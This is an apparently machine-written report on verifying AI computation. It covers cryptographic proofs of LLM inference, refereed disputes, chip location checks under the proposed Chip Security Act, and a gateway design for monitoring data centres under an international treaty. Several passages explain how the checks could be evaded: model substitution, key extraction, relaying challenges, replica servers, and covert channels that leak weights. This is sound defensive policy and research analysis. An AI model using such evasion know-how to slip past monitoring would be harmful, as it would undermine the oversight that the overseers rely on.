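s(k) = (5 + k)(8 + 2k) = 40 + 18k + 2k²

The true formula's two terms, s(0) and s(1), add up to 100, so the provider has to send an invented formula whose terms add up to 84, such as 40 + 2k + 2k². The verifier picks a random k, say 4, and works out A(2, 4) × B(4, 3) = 9 × 16 = 144. The invented formula gives 80, so the verifier catches the provider. Two different quadratic formulas can agree for at most two values of k, so the provider is very unlikely to escape detection when the verifier chooses from billions of values.

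A sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds, because each round halves the number of terms. At the end, the verifier needs only one value from A and one from B. If B holds the weights, the provider proves B's value using the commitment. A holds the previous layer's output, so A's value becomes a new claim about that layer. The verifier repeats the check for each earlier layer, working back from the answer until it reaches the prompt, which the customer already knows.

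In practice the provider derives each random number from a hash of everything it has sent so far, instead of waiting for the customer to send one. Lim and Yong showed that when such a hash chooses which pieces an audit samples, a prover can cheat by starting again until the sample misses the false piece. The same trick fails against a Sable proof because each attempt at forgery has about a 1 in 2¹⁰³ chance of success, so a provider making a billion billion attempts a second would need about 320,000 years.

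### The integer model

The equations have to hold exactly, so the provider cannot use ordinary GPU arithmetic, whose rounding depends on the order of additions. Solberg replaces the model with an integer version that fixes every rounding step. He also has to keep every number small enough, because a result that is wrong by exactly p looks correct modulo p.

The integer version is a somewhat different model. On a standard text, its most likely next token matched the 16-bit model's at 86.3% of positions, compared with 94–96% for two ordinary 8-bit copies. The difference was smaller on exams. It scored 81.8% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, compared with 83.2% for the original.

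Sable's weights are whole numbers from −127 to 127, so a valid proof would show a customer who paid for Llama 3.1 70B at 16-bit precision that she had received an 8-bit integer model instead. A provider that wants to offer proofs has to sell the integer model openly and persuade customers that it is good enough.

### From 15 minutes to 90 seconds

In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang's system zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass through the version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, after a one-off commitment that took 986 seconds. *ZKTorch* (2025), which can handle many kinds of model, took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights.

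Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. That is probably far too high, because it multiplies zkLLM's proving time of 803 seconds by the number of tokens, and by Solberg's account those 803 seconds already covered 2,048 tokens. A prover can process finished text in one pass, as a verifier does in statistical replay.

In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described such proofs as thousands of times slower than plain inference. Two systems from November 2026, Sable and FlashProve, are much faster. Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100 with 24 CPU cores.

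| System | Model | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | A few seconds | Under 200 kB | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, 17 billion used per token | 223 s for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 17 to 21 s per request | 19 MB per request | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 19 s | 141 MB | No |

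Per weight and token, Sable's proofs of Qwen2.5 are 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM's, partly because of a newer GPU. A Sable proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model, and about 90 times as long as running an ordinary 8-bit copy with fast software. FlashProve's overhead is similar, at about 72 times per GPU and 94 times under the heaviest load. Another system, Attestable, reportedly proves 53 tokens a second for Google's Gemma 4 31B on one H100, but noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that it had no public code by August.

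Systems that run on ordinary processors are limited to much smaller models. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, proves a run of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, in about 22 seconds. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured another system, DeepProve, at 104 seconds for the same model and 526 seconds for a larger version of GPT-2, with only 16 tokens of text.

FlashProve is fast, but it also proves less than Sable. By default, it proves only that a single token was the model's top choice given the text so far. An optional setting covers every token of a reply, but accepts some tokens that were not the top choice. The proof still passes if the provider cuts a reply short. Sable's proof covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the rule for when to stop.

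### Proving only some of the answers

If Sable's proving time and cost grow in proportion to model size, proving a 4,096-token request to a 70-billion-weight model would take a little over three minutes and cost about 14 cents. Generating the answer costs about a cent, so few customers would want a proof for every request.

The customer can collect answers and demand proofs for only a random few afterwards. If the provider sent one request in 20 to a cheaper model, 59 proofs, costing about $8 in total, would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those requests. Statistical replay costs a similar amount in this case but fails if results from honest GPUs differ too much. Proofs don't have this problem because the integer model gives the same result on every working chip.

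A provider that cannot prove an answer may claim that its server broke down. Solberg suggests that customers count such refusals.

A verifier can also check a random sample of the computation behind a single answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all the model's intermediate numbers, and the verifier asks to see those along random paths through the network. The provider takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit, and the verifier takes 12 milliseconds to check. zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run of a 7-billion-weight model used in the paper's tests. However, the sampling method reveals the weights along each path and can easily miss an error that affects only a few numbers.

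### Secret weights

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, because each one reveals 153 new places in the encoded weights. Solberg calculates that after about 19,000 proofs a customer could work out every weight. Producing a proof for Qwen2.5-32B costs 6.4 cents, so at that price a rival could copy a secret model of that size for about $1,200. To prevent this, the provider would have to mix random numbers into the encoded weights and the sum-check messages.

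FlashProve does hide the weights. The provider spends 39 minutes committing to the model, and one commitment is good for about 16 million requests.

A hidden commitment lets a customer check whether the model behind it has changed, though not whether the model is any good. If an outside evaluator tests the model behind a certain commitment and publishes the results, customers can confirm that their answers come from the model the evaluator tested. If the developer quietly switched its service to an 8-bit copy, its proofs would no longer match the commitment. The single-token test from the previous section would miss this switch.

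### Proofs of training

Proving how a provider trained a model is much harder. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that the proof for each 512 tokens of training data takes 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million weights and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the weights takes a further 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights.

Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, or about 4 billion pieces of 512 tokens each. At 130.6 seconds per proof, one machine would need about 16,000 years to prove them all. A verifier can therefore check only a random sample of the training. The sample would probably reveal a developer who had used a different model or dataset throughout, but not one who had added a few thousand harmful examples.

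### Refereed disputes

Customers who can find two providers and a referee can avoid most of the extra computation that proofs require. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum described such a scheme in 2011. Both providers run the same computation, and the customer accepts the result if their answers match. If the answers differ, the referee determines which provider is wrong without repeating the whole run.

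Suppose the run has a million steps and the providers first differ at step 700,000. The referee asks each provider for a hash of its computer's state after step 500,000. The hashes match, so the first difference comes later. The hashes after step 750,000 do not match, so the first difference is between those two steps. Each question halves the range, so about 20 narrow a million steps to one. The providers agree on the state before that step but not after it, so the referee computes the step and sees which provider was right.

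The number of questions grows slowly with the length of the run. Generating 1,000 tokens with a 70-billion-weight model takes about 140 trillion additions and multiplications, and 47 questions are enough to find a single wrong operation among them. With this method the customer pays for two runs, whereas a proof costs as much as 50 runs or more.

Refereed disputes require at least one honest provider, but not an honest majority. If four of five providers used the same 8-bit copy of the model, they would outvote the honest one, but the honest one would win a refereed dispute against each of them because the referee computes the disputed step itself. If all five used the 8-bit copy, there would be no dispute and the customer would not detect the substitution.

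Honest providers must also produce outputs that match bit for bit, or rounding differences alone will cause disputes. They can do this with the fixed-order software from the previous section or with an integer model. Cankaya (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used software to predict the exact output of four types of Nvidia GPU, so a referee may not need the same chips as the providers.

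Every provider also needs the weights, which rules out most secret models. The referee has to set deadlines, because a provider about to lose could stop answering.

### What a proof covers

A proof exposes both faults and deception. If a particle flips a bit during the calculation, the equations no longer hold, and the provider cannot produce a valid proof of the wrong answer. The row and column sums in an operator's own software can also catch such errors, but the customer can check a proof herself.

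Such proofs would suit an orbital data centre because the customer would not need to know the chips' error rate or who handled them before launch. Faults would spoil few proofs. At the rate Google measured for Trillium, a chip in orbit would make a silent error during about one in 38,000 proofs of 92.5 seconds each, and the operator could rerun those. Sending 141 megabytes to the ground for every proof would be a bigger problem. Solberg hopes to shrink the proofs by adding a second, shorter proof showing that a verifier would accept the first, but has built only part of this.

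The customer also has to check that the proof is for the prompt she sent. The provider may have added hidden instructions before it, and a proof for that longer input would also be valid. She therefore needs to see the model's full input.

A valid proof that a model was run correctly does not show what else the hardware did. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development, but inspectors would still need other evidence that the hardware did no undeclared work.

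### What the proofs rest on

FlashProve and Sable rely on hash functions. If somebody found a practical way to make two sets of weights with the same hash, a provider could commit to one model and use the other. Both systems also rely on mathematical limits on how often a few random checks can miss a list that doesn't fit the error-correcting code. Solberg uses only proven limits. Designers can make proofs shorter by assuming stronger limits that are only conjectured, but then a counterexample could weaken every proof that relies on them.

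zkLLM relies instead on the difficulty of certain problems about elliptic curves, and *NanoZK* (2026) on the related discrete logarithm problem. A large quantum computer could solve these problems. In return the proofs are small. NanoZK's take up less than 4 kilobytes for each half of a layer, though the paper tested only small layers.

Software bugs may be a more immediate risk. Anthropic's team used the proof assistant Lean to prove that FlashProve's protocol accepts only true statements and hides the weights. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same protocol. The team also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof. The team did not formally verify the program that produces the proofs. A bug in that program could leak the weights, but it should not make a false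 answer pass, because the verifier would reject the answer.

A provider with secret weights therefore has to plan further ahead than its customers. If someone breaks one of these proof systems in ten years, a customer who checked her proof today will have lost nothing, but a rival who saved old proofs might be able to extract the weights from them.

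## The Chip Security Act and checks on where a chip is

A proof that a model ran correctly does not show where the chip is. The US government wants to know because its export controls are meant to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. After Nvidia lawfully ships a chip to a cloud company in Malaysia, US officials have no easy way to find out whether it stays there.

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to come with some way to check where they are. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, but The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* reproduces Congress's status line, which shows a recorded vote of 42 to 0.

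The bill never reached a separate vote in the full House. Its supporters want to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the act by October. House and Senate leaders then agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, gave it on 3 December.

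As of 5 December, the Chip Security Act is not law. Both chambers still have to pass the combined defence act, and the president has to sign it. Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century, so the bill's chances look good, but the wording could change again.

### What the bill requires

Under the committee's text, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department must act within a year of enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip sent to a foreign country or passed on within one. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern".

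Huizenga offered a later version in June as an amendment to the defence act. That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), defines covered products by their export-control numbers, mainly 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. It applies only to products designed or marketed for data centres. It covers Nvidia's H100 and its successors, but not ordinary CPUs, network switches or chips that stay in the United States. Destinations of concern are China, the other countries under a US arms embargo, and any others that Commerce names.

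Commerce can choose among several mechanisms. The first is a periodic audit or inventory at the site where the chips are supposed to be. The second is a periodic attestation, which in this bill means a company's statement that all the chips are accounted for, not a report signed by the hardware. In the June text, the company must be American, a subsidiary of an American company, or one that Commerce considers reliable. An American company must also show that it keeps control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal. The third mechanism is a location check based on signal delay. Commerce can also accept any other mechanism that works about as well.

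So the bill does not require a tracker in every chip. The June text also states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch or a location check that needs new hardware.

An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), required a mechanism "that permits location verification". The committee's text requires only a check on whether the chip has gone somewhere forbidden, so an auditor can satisfy it by counting the GPUs in a Malaysian building, without locating any missing ones.

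Rehman also compares the committee's deadlines with those in the bill as introduced:

| Step | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Requiring the stronger mechanisms | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

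If the president signs the act this month, the basic mechanisms could arrive as late as December 2027 and the stronger ones around the end of 2030. The June text is also weaker in places than the committee's version. For example, it says only that Commerce "may" include a reporting requirement in its rule, which the committee's version obliges it to do.

CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the official cost estimate, projects that the government would spend $12 million on the law by 2031. Ten additional staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, would do most of the work.

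### Locating a chip with a clock

GPS is no use here, because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the alternative. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs it and sends it back, using the same kind of key as in attestation. The server measures how long the reply took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the reply time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

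d ≤ v × (t − s) / 2

Here t is the round-trip time, s is the time the chip takes to sign, and v is the signal's speed. We divide by two because the signal travels both ways.

Light in glass fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 2 milliseconds and signing takes almost no time, the signal travelled for at most 1 millisecond each way, so the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server. A careful verifier would set the limit at 300 kilometres, because a dishonest operator might build a microwave link, which carries signals at nearly the speed of light.

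Real networks make the circle bigger because cables seldom run straight and routers hold messages in queues. The server measures only the total time, so every extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the limit. If the same chip's reply takes 5 milliseconds because of traffic, the limit grows from 200 to 500 kilometres, and the area inside it becomes more than six times as large. The verifier can send many challenges and keep the fastest reply, which is the one least delayed by queues.

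Using more landmarks also narrows the chip's possible location. If two servers 300 kilometres apart each get a reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip must lie where their circles overlap, an area of about 18,000 square kilometres, compared with 126,000 for one circle.

Signing time is a weaker point. If the verifier subtracts 1 millisecond for it and the operator finds a way to sign instantly, the chip can be 100 kilometres further away than it seems. Subtracting nothing is safer but enlarges the circle the chip could be in.

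These errors are lopsided in the regulator's favour, because an operator can easily delay a reply and make a chip look further away, but cannot make the signal arrive early. Kuala Lumpur is about 1,900 kilometres from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, so a reply from Hainan would take at least 19 milliseconds by fibre and more than 12 by any route. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip that signed it is not in China. A reply that takes 30 milliseconds does not show whether the chip is in China.

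The same method could fix a weakness in the scheme for satellites, where an operator might have the satellite relay signatures from a server on Earth. A signal takes 4.3 milliseconds to travel to a satellite directly overhead at 650 kilometres and back. Relaying the challenge to the ground for signing would add at least another 4.3 milliseconds. A ground station would detect this delay, provided the satellite's chip signed quickly and at a steady speed.

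### How accurate it is

Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s, using Google's cloud servers as landmarks. Neither Transformer nor Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports how accurately the demonstration located the chips. The best figure for AI chips is an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. It puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal in fibre travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so this accuracy would require a landmark very close to the chip and a network with almost no other traffic.

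Export controls rarely need such precision. An error of several hundred kilometres does not matter in Kuala Lumpur, which is far from China, but Hanoi is only about 130 kilometres from the Chinese border. A server in Hanoi would need to receive a reply within 1.3 milliseconds to rule out China, even assuming the signal travelled by fibre. Places like this need either inspectors or landmarks near the data centre.

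Transformer reports that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Updating the chips' firmware might cost less than $1 million more.

### Ways around the check

Suppose a smuggler moves 1,000 GPUs from Malaysia to China and leaves an ordinary computer behind to answer the landmark's challenges. That computer does not have the GPUs' keys, so it must forward each challenge to China, and the added delay reveals the move. To avoid the delay, the smuggler would have to extract the keys and keep them in Malaysia. Each GPU has its own key, so the smuggler would need to extract 1,000 keys or find one flaw that exposed them all, though smugglers do have the physical access that such an attack requires.

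A smuggler can also switch the check off. A regulator would see that the chip had stopped responding, but honest owners' chips also stop responding when they break. At the rate of hardware failure in Meta's Llama 3 training, 100,000 GPUs would have about 37 failures a day. Even if only one in ten of those failures left a GPU permanently unresponsive, BIS would have about 1,300 such GPUs a year to explain, and smugglers could say that theirs were broken too.

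The verifier therefore has to see the broken chips. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends using signal delay as the main way to check location, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious cases. CSET judges this feasible at a "non-trivial cost" but warns of "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. It expects the checks to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, which is a more modest goal than proving where every chip is.

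### Inspections with notice

BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that smugglers can also fool auditors by filling the racks with replica servers that do not work, while the real ones run elsewhere. An auditor would miss this by only counting servers but would catch it by making each GPU sign a fresh challenge, unless the smuggler had also stolen the keys.

Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or unannounced. Operators with warning could remove incriminating objects before the auditors arrived. Rehman acknowledges having no legal background, but the wording does allow announced audits. Smuggling poses a slightly different problem because the evidence is an empty rack, which an operator with notice could fill with replicas or with chips borrowed from another site. The same GPUs could appear in two audits a week apart if nobody recorded which ones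 they were.

The word "periodic" allows surprise visits, so Commerce could require them in its rule. The auditor would not have to check every chip. If one GPU in ten were missing, an auditor who arrived without warning and asked to see 29 at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the missing ones. The same check might find nothing if the auditor gave a week's notice.

### The tool Nvidia already has

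In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their GPUs across data centres. It estimates where GPUs are from information the servers report and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the software. It has not given a start date. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that Nvidia will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

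The new rule makes it harder for a neocloud to lose chips without Nvidia noticing. It does less about a shell company that buys servers through a distributor and never installs the software. Nvidia has a conflict of interest, since it would be checking on its own customers. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, Nvidia is appointing a compliance chief who will report to the board as well as to chief executive Jensen Huang. CSET would rather have an independent party, certified by BIS, run the landmark servers.

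### The argument over the bill

Supporters first cite the scale of the smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The range is wide because undetected smuggling leaves few records, but indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced smuggling routes through universities and Southeast Asian ports that are still in use.

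In 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of any diversion, but this month he told senators that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Chairman Brian Mast says exporters need confidence that their chips will not end up with the Chinese military. Supporters also offer the industry a possible benefit, as the June text asks Commerce to recommend whether countries could buy chips more freely if the chips had security mechanisms.

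The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, said in an interview on 12 November that the reaction of Nvidia's own people in technical discussions had been "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the interview from MIT Technology Review. Foster said that Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond when asked to confirm it.

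Foster's account is weak evidence by itself, since he wants the bill to pass. Nvidia's announcement eighteen days later is much better evidence, because a company would be unlikely to impose location software on its customers if it thought the software could not work. The association's concern about testing is still reasonable, because a tool that works for customers who want to track their own GPUs has not yet been tested against smugglers trying to hide a million dollars' worth of chips.

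The other dispute is about security. Firmware that responds to location requests adds code to every exported chip, and attackers could exploit a bug in it on all of them. The bill also permits a government list of who owns each chip and where it is, which would be a target for theft. Chinese authorities have already questioned whether Nvidia's chips are secure. Nvidia replied that its chips have no kill switches or back doors and that both are bad ideas. It worries that foreign customers will view a location check as something similar. If they switch to Huawei, the United States will have less control over their computing.

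For a location check, the chip only has to sign a number, so the check needs neither a kill switch nor access to the customer's data. The bill still requires Commerce to assess whether stronger mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities. The 2025 draft did not oblige Commerce to require anything that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The June text changes this to "meaningfully undermine", which leaves more room for a mechanism that weakens security somewhat.

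### A known address and an unknown program

Verifying a chip's location does not show what it computes. A GPU that responds from Kuala Lumpur in 2 milliseconds may be serving the promised 16-bit model, serving an 8-bit copy of it, or training a model for the Chinese military. A chip that multiplies incorrectly can also pass a location check, just as it can pass attestation.

A chip's location also does not reveal who is using it. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats location, user and use as separate things to verify. For example, Chinese companies have rented advanced chips in other countries' data centres while the hardware was where its licence required it to be.

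Commerce restricted such rentals in November 2026. Its new rule requires data centres abroad to get a licence before supplying Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance, roughly that of 760 H100s. Nvidia now also asks neoclouds for customer lists before it allocates chips, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). These lists can reveal a Chinese company that rents under its own name, but not one that rents through a front company in Singapore.

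## Monitoring a data centre under an international agreement

A location check can show that a chip is in the right building, but states that agreed to limit AI development would also need to know what the chip was computing. For example, two rival states might promise not to train models above a certain size. Neither would hand over its model weights or its customers' data as proof, or trust a report signed by a chip that the other could have tampered with.

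*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which Naci Cankaya and four colleagues published in April 2026, proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" for monitoring a data centre under an international agreement. The device would record all data that enters or leaves the data centre without showing the verifier any of it. So far it exists only as a software simulation.

### One gate for all the traffic

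A data centre exchanges prompts, answers and files with the outside world over a small number of optical fibres. Far more data moves between the chips inside, but anyone outside can only use a model through those fibres. The gateway would sit on those fibres. The design assumes that guards, cameras and sensors prevent data from entering or leaving any other way.

Traffic arrives encrypted, so the gateway sits just behind the point where the data centre decrypts it. The gateway first cleans each packet, the small unit in which networks send data, to close covert channels, which are ways of hiding messages in monitored traffic. The cleaning uses random numbers that neither side may choose alone. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, then both reveal their numbers and the gateway combines them. The result has a 1 wherever the two numbers differ and a 0 elsewhere, so 0110 and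 1011 give 1101. It is random as long as at least one side chose at random.

The gateway then hashes the packets in groups and sends the verifier only the hashes. The operator keeps the original data. For example, a group might contain 150 packets, each carrying one token. If the model answers one prompt with 120 tokens and the next with 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier challenges that hash, even months later, the operator has to supply both prompts and both answers to a secure facility, which reruns the model and checks that it produces the same packets and the same hash.

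The number of packets hashed together is a compromise. If the gateway hashed every packet separately, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would produce about 200 petabytes of hashes a year. One hash a month would take almost no space, but checking it would mean repeating a month of work. Very small groups would also let the verifier guess what the packets contained. A model's vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens, so a verifier could hash every possible one-token packet in advance and look up the answer. The paper calculates that a fast hashing chip could work out up to about seven tokens of ordinary text in a month, and suggests putting at least ten in each message. Hashing 100 packets together also prevents this guessing.

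The operator's own records take up more space. If every token travelled in its own 200-byte message, a deliberately wasteful assumption, the same cluster would send out 1,260 petabytes a year. Storing that would take 45,000 hard drives costing about €22.5 million, which the paper puts at less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

### Using glass instead of a trusted chip

The gateway relies on optical splitters. A single chip that both sides trusted would be simpler, but rival states are unlikely to agree on who should make it. The simplest kind of splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that part of the light in one passes into the other. Splitters contain no electronics, and an inspector can examine them under a microscope.

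The verifier supplies the chip that calculates the hashes. The operator worries that this chip will also send out secrets, so a splitter on the chip's output gives the operator a copy of everything the chip sends. The operator has the original data and knows the hashing rule, so it can calculate each hash itself and compare it with the chip's output.

The hashes then pass through a chip belonging to the operator, which sends them on at times the verifier's chip cannot influence. This closes another possible covert channel, but the operator could now alter the hashes, so a second splitter returns a copy to the verifier's chip, which checks that nothing has changed.

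Each side has to trust only its own chips and some glass optical parts, but this works only if the fibres run where the plan shows them. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya treats physical security as a precondition. He wants continuous monitoring of who enters the building and which devices they touch. He also wants random inspections of the optical parts, in which inspectors could remove a splitter without warning and take it to a laboratory.

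### How many records to challenge

The verifier cannot replay everything, so it challenges records at random. Call a record false if the operator cannot reproduce it from the work it declared, and let p be the fraction of false records. One random challenge misses them with probability 1 − p, and k independent challenges all miss with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

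P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 challenges have about a 96% chance of finding one. Rarer cheating takes more work to catch:

| Share of records that are false | Challenges for a 95% chance | Chance with 3,200 challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 96% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 27% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 3% |

For small p, the verifier needs about 3/p challenges, which is the rule of three from radiation testing again. This number does not depend on the size of the data centre. The chance of detection also grows as checks are repeated. If an operator falsified one record in 10,000, a verifier that made 3,200 challenges every day would have only a 27% chance of catching the operator on any given day, but a 96% chance over ten days.

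The smallest p that matters depends on the agreement. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, could perform 10²⁴ operations, the stricter limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, with 0.03% of a year's capacity. If 0.03% of records were false, about 9,400 challenges a year would probably find one.

Training doesn't produce records in proportion to the work, because after months of computing only one file has to leave the building. A one-terabyte model is less than a millionth of the 1,260 petabytes the cluster sends out in a year. If the operator passed the file off as ordinary answers, the verifier would need about 3.8 million challenges, or 10,000 a day for a year, to have a 95% chance of finding a piece of it.

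That number is large, but it may be achievable because the checks would be automatic. Cankaya also suggests that operators publish a list showing which hashes belong to answers and which to file transfers. The verifier could then examine the file transfers most closely, and the secure facility could check whether the list was accurate.

Mathematical proofs might eventually replace replay. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs running zkLLM, the 2024 proof system, could prove about 11,000 requests a day to a model with 13 billion weights. That is one in every 1.6 million requests handled by a fleet of 200,000 GPUs. If no proof failed that day, a verifier could still be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests were false.

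### Inside the secure facility

The facility that replays the records must handle the operator's weights and its customers' data, so neither side can run it alone. Cankaya would build it inside the operator's data centre, with only a few controlled links to outside networks. The weights would then never leave the building, even encrypted.

The facility would contain at least three small clusters: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Their chips and software would be as different as possible. Each cluster receives the same records, checks them against the hash and reruns the model. The facility releases a result only if all the clusters agree. If the checks pass, the result contains only the hashes that the verifier had challenged.

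This rule is stricter than the majority vote that engineers use to guard against faults, because the operator would not accept a release that its own machine had rejected. It also causes more interruptions. If each of three clusters made a mistake in one check in 100,000 and the verifier made 3,200 checks a day, the clusters would disagree about once every ten days.

The clusters need powerful GPUs, the kind of chip that a state cannot be sure it can trust. Cankaya would put a small, simple chip in charge of each GPU. The small chip gives the GPU the prompt and the weights but withholds the answer that the operator claims to have sent, then compares that answer with the GPU's. Without the claimed answer to copy, a GPU altered to protect the operator could pass the check only by doing the calculation.

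Leaks matter more in the secure facility than in the rest of the data centre, because the facility puts the verifier's own programmable machines next to the operator's secrets, and even a few leaked bits could matter. For the main servers, Cankaya thinks that engineers could limit covert channels to less than a kilobit a second. At a kilobit a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak out. The secure facility may fill only three racks, which makes extreme precautions more practical there.

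A much larger leak remains in the model's answers because ordinary replay tolerates small rounding differences. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs could still leak 40 megabits a second in the worst case, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The paper makes this leak the main target for further work. The remedy is exact replay, for which Cankaya would have the operator log everything that affects rounding, including how many requests the GPU handled together at each step, so that the facility could repeat the arithmetic bit for bit.

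### When a record does not match

A mismatch does not prove that the operator cheated, because a particle may have flipped a bit or the checking software may have mishandled an unusual case. These errors matter more under exact replay, where even one wrong bit counts as a mismatch.

Honest data centres would certainly produce some records that fail to replay. Suppose that one GPU in a thousand has a defect that spoils one in a hundred of its records. One record in 100,000 would then fail, and a verifier making 3,200 challenges a day would hit one about once a month.

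The agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every such case as a violation, but if it accepted every excuse, an operator could blame broken hardware whenever it was caught. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for typical false alarms and agree in advance on a procedure for disclosing progressively more information until they find the cause. A natural step would be to replay other records from the same GPU and then remove it for testing. ByteDance's experience suggests that the test could easily miss a fault, since the manufacturers' diagnostic tools failed to detect most of its faulty GPUs.

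The threat of detection can deter cheating even if monitoring cannot settle every case. Cankaya assumes that a state in the agreement wants to keep any cheating secret, so it will not cheat if the chance of detection times the harm from being caught exceeds what it hopes to gain. The records can be challenged for as long as the agreement requires, so an operator who fools the current software could still be caught with a later version.

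### From design to hardware

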